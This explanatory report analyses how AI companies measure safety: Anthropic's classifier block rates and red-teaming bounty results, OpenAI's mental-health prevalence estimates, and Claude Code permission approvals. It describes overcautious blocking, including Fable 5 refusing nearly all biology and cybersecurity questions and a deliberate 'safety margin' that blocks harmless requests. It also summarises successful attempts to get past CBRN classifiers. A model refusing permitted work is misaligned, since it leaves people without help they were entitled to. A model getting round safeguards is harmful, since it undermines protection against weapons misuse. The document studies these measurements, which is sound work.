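Ratings and resolution rates describe answers that customers received, and safeguards add a count of the exchanges (a user's message and the model's answer) that the company stopped. Anthropic runs programs called Constitutional Classifiers alongside its Claude models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The name comes from the "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and what to block, which Anthropic uses to generate artificial training examples. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

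### Two stages and four rates

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a second-generation system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an older model. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula that turns the numbers inside the model into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes, averaging over recent tokens so that one odd token does not trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second stage, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two:

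final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability of harm. If the probe's estimate is 90% and the classifier's is 10%, the combined estimate is about 55%. The system blocks an exchange only if the final score passes a separate threshold. Customers never notice a first-stage flag that the second stage clears.

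Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which flagged 0.05% of all exchanges and cleared about 109 of every 110 it received. If two companies had the same system and traffic, one that published only its first-stage rate would seem to have about 110 times as much dangerous traffic as one that published its final rate.

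| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage flag rate | Exchanges sent to the second stage ÷ all exchanges | 5.5% |
| Final flag rate | Exchanges over the final threshold ÷ all exchanges | 0.05% |
| Refusal rate | Exchanges that the classifier blocks or the model itself declines ÷ all exchanges | Not given |
| False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges flagged ÷ all harmless exchanges | Not measured |

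Cunningham and colleagues call the same 0.05% figure both a "flag rate" and a "refusal rate". The table separates the two terms because classifier decisions don't include requests that Claude itself declines.

The false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, because even if all 5,000 flags were mistakes, they would be 5,000 out of almost 10 million harmless exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which, taken literally, would mean every flag was wrong. The paper itself describes the sample only as production traffic and doesn't report anyone sorting the harmless exchanges from the harmful ones.

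### Thresholds and shadow deployment

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for several systems so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. For the first stage of an earlier two-stage system, they instead set the threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attempts to get past the safeguards. More false positives are acceptable at the first stage because it doesn't block anyone.

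The 0.1% is therefore a setting, so only the rate on live traffic is a finding. Two systems with the same 0.1% setting flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic. They guarded different models, so the difference may come from the traffic as well as the classifiers. Whatever the cause, the rate on a public set of conversations poorly predicts how many customers a classifier will block.

In shadow deployment, which Uber also used for its guardrail, the company scores live traffic without acting on the scores. This gives a better prediction because the mix of requests is real, and users aren't inconvenienced if the threshold is badly set. Cunningham and colleagues obtained the 0.05% this way, so it is the share of exchanges that the system would have blocked.

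The number of blocks can still change once the system starts acting. It can rise because people often rephrase a blocked message and try again. If half of the 5,000 did so once and the system blocked them again, the count would be 7,500. The number can also fall, because a suspicious conversation continues in shadow mode and may produce several flags, whereas a real block might have ended it after the first.

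### The cost of screening everything

Two stages save money because the expensive classifier sees only part of the traffic:

cost per exchange = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

In the earlier two-stage system, the first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the system uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so reducing its compute would save the most.

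The probe needs little computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With a first stage that adds almost no computation and an escalation rate of 5.5%, the average falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the eightfold saving the researchers report. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, while its first-generation classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model they guarded.

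### Where the 0.38% came from

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. If both were shares of exchanges, blocks per 10 million exchanges would have fallen from 38,000 to 5,000.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared refusals with and without classifiers in 5,000 random conversations from claude.ai. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with classifiers, or 19 more conversations. Anthropic reported in its announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that this increase was not statistically significant. If the model without classifiers refused 2% of conversations, for example, the difference between two separate samples of 5,000 would have a margin of error of almost 0.6 percentage points, so an increase of 0.38 could easily be chance.

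Cunningham and colleagues later cite the figure as "a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic", omitting the comparison with an unguarded model and the uncertainty. The unit also changed from conversations to queries. If a conversation has eight exchanges and each has an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 0.4% of conversations will contain at least one flag. The change of unit alone could then account for the whole drop.

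The subject matter also differs, because the 0.38% figure is for a classifier that covers only chemical weapons. The table lists the other rates the two papers report.

| System | Reported rate | Per 10 million | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype, all CBRN weapons | About 44% | 4.4 million | Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved version, all CBRN weapons | 1.74% | 174,000 | False positives on claude.ai traffic |
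| Improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | 38,000 | Increase in refusals in 5,000 conversations |
| First-generation design, rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 0.073% | 7,300 | Live queries refused |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 0.038% | 3,800 | Live queries refused |
| Earlier two-stage system | 0.036% | 3,600 | Live queries refused |
| Final system with the probe | 0.050% | 5,000 | Live queries flagged in shadow deployment |

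The final system reduced blocks by 97%, 87% or 32%, depending on which row is the starting point. The 32% reduction, from 0.073% to 0.050%, is the fairest comparison because both figures are shares of live queries for classifiers covering CBRN weapons, though the models and dates differ. The final system flagged a larger share of live queries than the two designs just before it, and its main advantage over them was lower computing cost.

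### What a count of blocks leaves out

A count of blocks includes both correct and mistaken blocks and omits harmful exchanges that were not blocked. Both hypothetical cases below would produce Anthropic's figure of 5,000 flags per 10 million exchanges.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Correctly blocked | 900 | 4,500 |
| Wrongly blocked | 4,100 | 500 |
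| Missed | 100 | 15,500 |
| Precision | 18% | 90% |
| Recall | 90% | 22.5% |

In case A, the classifier catches nearly all harmful exchanges, but most of the exchanges it blocks are harmless. In case B, nearly all the exchanges it blocks are harmful, but it misses three-quarters of the harmful ones. Reviewers could tell the cases apart by reading 200 blocked exchanges, since about 36 would be harmful in case A and 180 in case B. Missed harmful exchanges would be harder to find, because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges would contain about 15 in case B and probably none in case A.

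When harm is that rare, a second detector is a more practical way to look for cases the first one missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, Claude follows a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. It reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

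The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so harm that both missed doesn't lower it. The method also covers many kinds of misuse besides weapons. But it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. A 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100,000 mistaken flags per 10 million conversations. That would be far too many to block, but reviewers can use the priority scores to start with the most serious cases.

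A count of blocks also does not cover traffic that no classifier screened. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that a company risk assessment found these classifiers had been off for contractors' exchanges for 11 months. At a flag rate of 0.05%, they would have flagged about 66,500 of the 133 million exchanges, although contractors' requests may differ greatly from customers'. With the classifiers off, the block count for this traffic would be zero, as it would be for perfectly safe traffic. Publishing the share of exchanges screened alongside the number blocked would prevent that confusion.

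### Paid attempts to get past the classifiers

Live traffic can't show how well a classifier resists determined attackers, because successful attacks produce no block. Anthropic therefore pays outsiders to attack its classifiers, a practice called red-teaming. Participants receive eight questions about CBRN weapons that the system should not answer and look for one method that gets detailed answers to all of them. Payments for the later systems went up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues count a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it works on more than five questions and the answers have at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

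| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Earlier two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the system were as easy to defeat as the first-generation design, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the tests for the two later systems by raising the rewards, replacing four of the eight questions and giving testers more information.

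The discovery rate is useful for comparing systems that similar people tested in similar ways. It doesn't measure the chance that a customer's harmful request will succeed, because most of the testers' queries are failed experiments and a method that works once can work again. Results also depend on who takes part. In the first generation's paid programme, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on every question. A public trial of a newer version began in February 2025, and one team found such a method within a week. Experts outside the paid programme also defeated the earlier two-stage system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

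### Fallbacks and false positives on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has since published a much higher figure for a newer model, Fable 5. Its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. These classifiers also cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one triggers, an older Claude model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

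Five per cent is 100 times 0.05%, but it is a share of sessions, which can contain many requests. At 50 requests per session, a 0.1% chance of a fallback on each request would produce a fallback in about 4.9% of sessions. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check files, search results and other material the model reads, as well as what the user types. Material the user did not write can therefore trigger a fallback.

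Some of the fallbacks occur because Anthropic deliberately blocks requests it knows are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these requests as a "safety margin". Anthropic later explained how it sorts cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Creating ransomware | Block |
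| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in | Block, until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding weaknesses that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

When a safety classifier stops Fable 5 from helping a security consultant who has a client's permission to break in, the block doesn't count as a false positive because it follows Anthropic's rules. If the same classifier blocks a programmer's debugging request, that does count as a false positive. A company can therefore lower its false-positive rate by changing which requests it intends to block, without answering any more of them.

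Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. If it still catches everything it should, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks was unnecessary under the new rules. Anthropic checked that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but did not report how often it misses such research.

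Anthropic charges customers for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears. It does this only for biology and two other categories, because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. The company evidently estimates a rate for each category, but it has not published them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, also gives no rate, although it warns that legitimate activity "may occasionally be flagged".

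Users can report a block they consider wrong only if they know it happened. At launch, some of Fable 5's safeguards were invisible to users. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had made them invisible because such safeguards could be narrower and have very few false positives. It apologised and made them visible within days. Complaints may well have risen afterwards even if the classifiers made no more mistakes than before.

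### Four reasons for a rising count

Blocks can increase for reasons other than an increase in misuse. For example, growth in total traffic raises the number of blocks, though not the rate.

| Reason | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| More misuse | An unchanged classifier flags more within each subject, and reviewers confirm that the extra flags are harmful |
| More traffic on sensitive subjects | The share of such requests rises, while the flag rate within each subject stays the same |
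| A stricter threshold | The old and new settings give different counts on the same saved exchanges |
| A changed model | The same requests produce more flags when the new model answers them |

The mix of subjects can greatly affect the overall block rate. Suppose 1% of exchanges concern biology or chemistry, and the classifier blocks 4% of those but only 0.01% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.05%. If the scientific share doubles to 2%, perhaps because a university term begins, the overall rate rises to 0.09%, although nobody's behaviour has become more dangerous. The overall rate also doesn't show the effect on scientists, whose exchanges on these subjects are blocked 400 times as often as other exchanges in this example.

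Outside tests of Fable 5 show the same effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model fell back in about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

Thresholds and models often change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, but also updated the safeguards to produce fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Even with fixed thresholds, a new model could change the number of blocked exchanges. The classifiers examine answers as well as questions, so they have less to flag when the model itself declines more requests. A probe also depends on the internal numbers of one model.

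A company can separate these causes only by keeping some exchanges and scoring them again. Anthropic now retains all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. It could run an old classifier and a new one on the same requests within that period.

### Banned accounts and appeals

Anthropic publishes data on appeals against account bans, but not how many blocked exchanges it later judged harmless. The figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

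| | July to December 2024 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 4.2% | 10.6% |

Most of the increase was recent, since the January 2026 edition gives 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. The total combines several kinds of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so readers can't tell from it whether misuse grew eightfold in six months or the company got better at finding accounts that broke its rules.

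The 42,000 successful appeals set a minimum for the number of mistaken bans, about 0.4% of all bans. If the people who didn't appeal had been as likely to win, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. That is probably too high, because someone banned by mistake has more reason to appeal than someone running many fake accounts. The higher success rate in 2026 could mean that bans had become less accurate or reviewers more lenient. Staff could find out by reviewing a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed.

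## Rare and sensitive conversations: OpenAI's measurements in ChatGPT

A company can block a request for help with a weapon, but blocking a message from someone who is thinking about suicide could leave that person alone. In such conversations, OpenAI usually lets ChatGPT keep answering and tries to change how it answers. Counting blocks therefore doesn't measure how often these conversations occur or how well the model responds, so OpenAI has to estimate both.

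When OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update in April 2025, it named emotional over-reliance as a possible safety concern. Around that time, its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company did not see how common such signs were.

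### The estimates of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of conversation.

| Subject | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
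| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculates that the user rates amount to 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other two categories.

The estimates are based on signs in text, not diagnoses. They omit people in crisis who never mention it to ChatGPT, and they don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse. Platformer also cites a survey figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The gap between that figure and OpenAI's 0.15% isn't evidence that ChatGPT users are at lower risk, because the survey counts any serious thoughts over a year, while OpenAI counts only explicit signs of planning or intent in one week.

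The user rates are higher than the message rates because one matching conversation is enough to count a user for the week, while most of that person's messages may be about other things. If both rates cover the same period, they are related as follows:

message rate = user rate × (matching messages per affected user ÷ total messages per average user)

For psychosis or mania, the message rate is one-seventh of the user rate. If the average user sends 35 messages a week, an affected user sends an average of five that show signs. For emotional attachment, the same assumption gives an average of seven messages. The calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the message rate includes implicit signs and the user rate does not.

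A few people can also account for a very large number of messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was 82, so some conversations were far longer than most. In a message rate, these 19 people would have as much weight as about 11,000 people who sent 35 messages each, whereas a user rate would count each of them once.

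The three user rates add up to 0.37%, or almost 3 million people, but this counts some people more than once because, as OpenAI notes, some users show signs of more than one problem, such as self-harm and emotional reliance. The number of different people could be as low as 1.2 million if the groups overlapped completely. Futurism's *By the Numbers* reports that 2.4 million people were confiding suicidal thoughts, twice what 0.15% of 800 million gives. The error may have come from adding the suicide and emotional reliance groups together, which gives the same figure.

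### Detecting one message in 10,000

Nobody can read all of ChatGPT's messages, so an estimate of this kind depends on automatic detection. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the messages that show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The table shows its results for 10 million messages, of which 0.01% are true cases.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
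| Other messages | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| All messages | 10,949 | 9,989,051 | 10,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,949 flags are correct, a precision of about 9%. The flag rate is 0.11%, so a company that published it as the prevalence would report eleven times the true prevalence, even though its detector rarely misclassifies a message.

OpenAI describes the same problem in a footnote. It has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations, much as an accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that signs of psychosis or mania are equally rare, appearing in one in 10,000 messages.

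If the company knows how accurate its detector is, it can correct the flag rate:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

With the figures above, this gives the correct 0.01%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the company estimated that rate at 0.09% instead of 0.1%, it would calculate a prevalence of about 0.02%, twice the true value. With an estimate of 0.105%, it would calculate less than 0.005%.

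OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, and calls them an initial analysis. It doesn't give the precision or recall of its detectors, or a margin of error, so outsiders can't tell whether the true rate behind a reported 0.01% might be half or twice that.

The same detector would have much higher precision where true cases are more common. Its precision would be 32% at a prevalence of 0.05%, and 98% in a crisis service where 5% of messages were true cases. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) makes a similar projection for three filters that detect mental health crises.

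People can check the flags, but the detector in the example would produce about 1.1 million of them for every billion messages, of which 95,000 would be correct. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content. Finding the missed cases would be harder, since only about one unflagged message in 200,000 would be a true case.

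The precision a company needs depends on what it does with a flag. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it is a minor annoyance, but wrongly telling a parent that their child is suicidal could do real harm. A company can therefore set a low threshold for showing the number and require a higher one, or a human check, before it contacts anyone.

### Rerouting, crisis lines and breaks

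OpenAI uses several measures that change a conversation without ending it. A router can move sensitive conversations to models that OpenAI considers safer. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom and to an online directory elsewhere. It also suggests a break during very long sessions. Classifiers block some answers that violate the model's safety training.

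The suggestion to take a break came from the month-long study by OpenAI and MIT researchers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the company set the idea aside until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

Other measures alert people outside the conversation. Parents can receive notifications about a linked teenager's account. For adults, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an optional feature, announced in 2026, that lets users choose someone OpenAI may notify if they seem to be at serious risk of self-harm. If automatic monitoring detects such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case before OpenAI sends any notice.

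OpenAI treats threats to other people differently, and its reviewers may refer an imminent threat to the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports the company's figure of more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show how many of the threats were real.

A count of any of these actions measures how often OpenAI intervened, but not whether the intervention helped. If ChatGPT displays a helpline number a million times, many people might call it, or nobody might. The count can also rise without an increase in distress, as a count of blocks can. Other measures would better indicate whether people were helped.

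| Action | What a count shows | What would show more |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | A different model answered | Clinicians' ratings of both models' answers to the same conversation, without knowing which is which |
| Helpline number | ChatGPT displayed it | The share of people who contacted the service, and whether they later felt safer |
| Break reminder | ChatGPT displayed it | Time away and later wellbeing, compared with similar users who got no reminder |
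| Notice to a parent or chosen contact | OpenAI sent it | How soon that person got in touch, and whether the user found it helpful |

OpenAI has published one result that goes beyond a count, and it concerns break reminders for teenagers. According to the Reuters story in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared. The story mentions no comparison group, and many of these conversations would have ended soon anyway. If, for example, 40% of equally long chats end within five minutes without a reminder, the reminder affected fewer than one in ten conversations.

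OpenAI could measure this by randomly leaving out some reminders. It could not ethically withhold a crisis line from people who may need it, but it could show half of them a button and the other half a phone number, then compare how many in each group reached a counsellor. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that pressing a button might be easier than switching to a phone app.

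Even that would leave out people who decline a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines what happens when the assistant has made the recommended referral and the person keeps talking. Researchers can also ask people directly about their experiences. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) examines how people with suicidal thoughts and other serious mental health problems come to use AI for support and how they respond to those exchanges afterwards.

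### Three measures of improvement

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating answers or giving advice. OpenAI reported three kinds of results for the update.

| Subject | Fall in undesired answers in live traffic | Fall in undesired answers, as judged by clinicians | Automated score, before and after |
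|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The live-traffic figures are estimates of how much less often ChatGPT gave real users answers that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines, mostly compared with the August version of GPT-5. They are the closest of the three to what users experienced, but they depend on finding rare conversations. They are also relative, and OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so a 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. For suicide and self-harm, the fall also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the model.

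Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model with the older GPT-4o by reviewing more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations, so the results rest on professional judgment but don't represent ordinary use.

The automated scores are the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards in more than 1,000 difficult test conversations on each subject. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that language models grade the answers and that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Testing on the old models' failures probably makes the improvement look larger than it would on a fresh set of conversations. The addendum's main metric also checks only that an answer contains nothing OpenAI disallows, so an answer can pass without being much help.

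The clinicians saw a smaller improvement than the live-traffic estimates suggest, and using GPT-4o as the baseline doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If the update then cut the remaining poor answers by 65%, the total reduction from GPT-4o would be about 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), but the clinicians found a 39% reduction for psychosis and mania. They may have judged harder conversations or applied stricter standards.

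Clinicians also disagreed with one another. Two of them agreed on whether an answer was desirable in 71–77% of cases. If each approved half of all answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 71–77% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. An automated score of 97% therefore means that the answers nearly always satisfied OpenAI's grader, not that clinicians would nearly always approve of them.

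News coverage sometimes confused results on the difficult tests with live use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* says OpenAI admits that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. That figure appears to come from subtracting the 91% score on the suicide and self-harm test from 100%. The test uses conversations chosen for their difficulty and scores more than helpline referrals. OpenAI states that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic.

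*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tries to estimate more carefully how many undesired answers people receive each month. It starts from the 0.15% and lists the assumptions the estimate needs. For example, one user may have several matching conversations, and a conversation that lasts more than a week may be counted more than once. The estimate also treats users of all ages alike and uses ChatGPT to represent every chatbot. OpenAI could make most of these assumptions unnecessary by publishing the number of matching conversations and the share with an undesired answer.

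There is some outside evidence of improvement. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises.

### Risk that emerges over time

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should prevent. OpenAI also found that its classifiers had sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less severe than it was.

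A long conversation gives the model more chances to produce an unsafe answer even if its safeguards don't weaken. To tell whether they weaken, a company has to compare the failure rate early in a conversation with the rate much later. An average over all messages would mostly reflect short chats.

OpenAI's October tests included long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The company estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

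A detector that reads one message at a time can also miss a risk spread over several chats. Someone may describe despair on Monday and ask a question on Thursday that is worrying only in light of Monday's chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduces "safety summaries" for such cases. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern.

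The company tested these changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | Safe responses improved by 50% | Improved by 16% |
| Across several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | Improved by 39% | Improved by 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the rates of safe responses before and after the update. Because a rate can't exceed 100%, the earlier rate was at most 67% if the 50% increase was relative, or at most 50% if it was in percentage points. Either way, ChatGPT failed to give the intended safe response in at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm tests before the update. Those tests were deliberately hard, so the failure rate in live use was probably much lower.

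Summaries can introduce errors. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious in later conversations or cause it to overlook a real danger. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. This suggests the summaries do little harm to ordinary use, but not whether they help the few people they are meant for.

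### Missing updates and outside tests

Platformer welcomed the October 2025 figures and hoped OpenAI would publish new ones within six months or a year. OpenAI's updates of February and May 2026 contain no new prevalence estimates, and *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, from November 2026, still cites the 0.15% figure. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, and 0.15% of them would be over 1.5 million people, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the share has changed.

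New figures might not settle that either. OpenAI cautions that its definitions and tools will change, so later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones unless it also runs the old detectors on the new conversations.

OpenAI also decides what counts as a desired answer, trains the model on that definition and reports how often the model meets it. A mistake in the definition would affect both the training and the score. Outsiders can apply their own standards, but without access to private chats they have to use public conversations, donated ones or ones they write themselves.

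The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, has tested ChatGPT's protections for teenagers in this way. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features for users under 18. The institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists figures missing from the announcement, including how often the system fails to alert a parent when it should and how long alerts take to arrive.

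The Youth AI Safety Institute then looked for missed alerts itself. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. ChatGPT also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made.

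Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the result per prompt, which is hard to interpret because one alert may cover several messages and some prompts may not have warranted one. The number of accounts is a better denominator. If the alert system was active and caught even a quarter of the accounts that warranted an alert, the chance of no alerts from 12 such independent accounts would be about 3%.

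OpenAI disputes that the system was active. It told Reuters that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that most of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alerts.

The institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. Waiting for repeated signs could reduce false alarms when true cases are rare, but a parent would get no alert the first time a teenager mentions suicide.

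## Permission requests and stopped actions: Claude Code

A coding agent can delete files or change a company's servers, so its developers try to catch mistaken actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Recent versions start in auto mode unless the user or employer has chosen otherwise.

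Suppose Claude proposes a command that deletes a folder. In Manual mode, Claude Code first checks the command against saved rules, which may allow or forbid it. If the rules do neither, the user sees the command and can approve it, approve it and not be asked again about commands of that kind, or refuse it. Claude then continues with the result or looks for another approach. The user can also interrupt at any time.

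| Indicator | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Approval share | Requests that users approve ÷ requests shown |
| Automatic block rate | Actions that the checking model stops ÷ actions it reviews |
| Interruption rate | Turns that users interrupt ÷ all turns |

A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. A permission request counts as a constraint activation because the session continues once the user answers. An action that auto mode stops counts as a barrier rejection.

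These counts are useful only if the log records who or what made each decision. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Cowork, a related product, lists an event that records each decision as "accept" or "reject" along with its source, such as a saved setting or the user. Without the source, a company could mistake an automatic approval from a rule saved months ago for one the user had just given.

### Approval shares of 93% and 97%

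Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer unwanted actions. Anthropic doesn't give the sample or period behind either figure.

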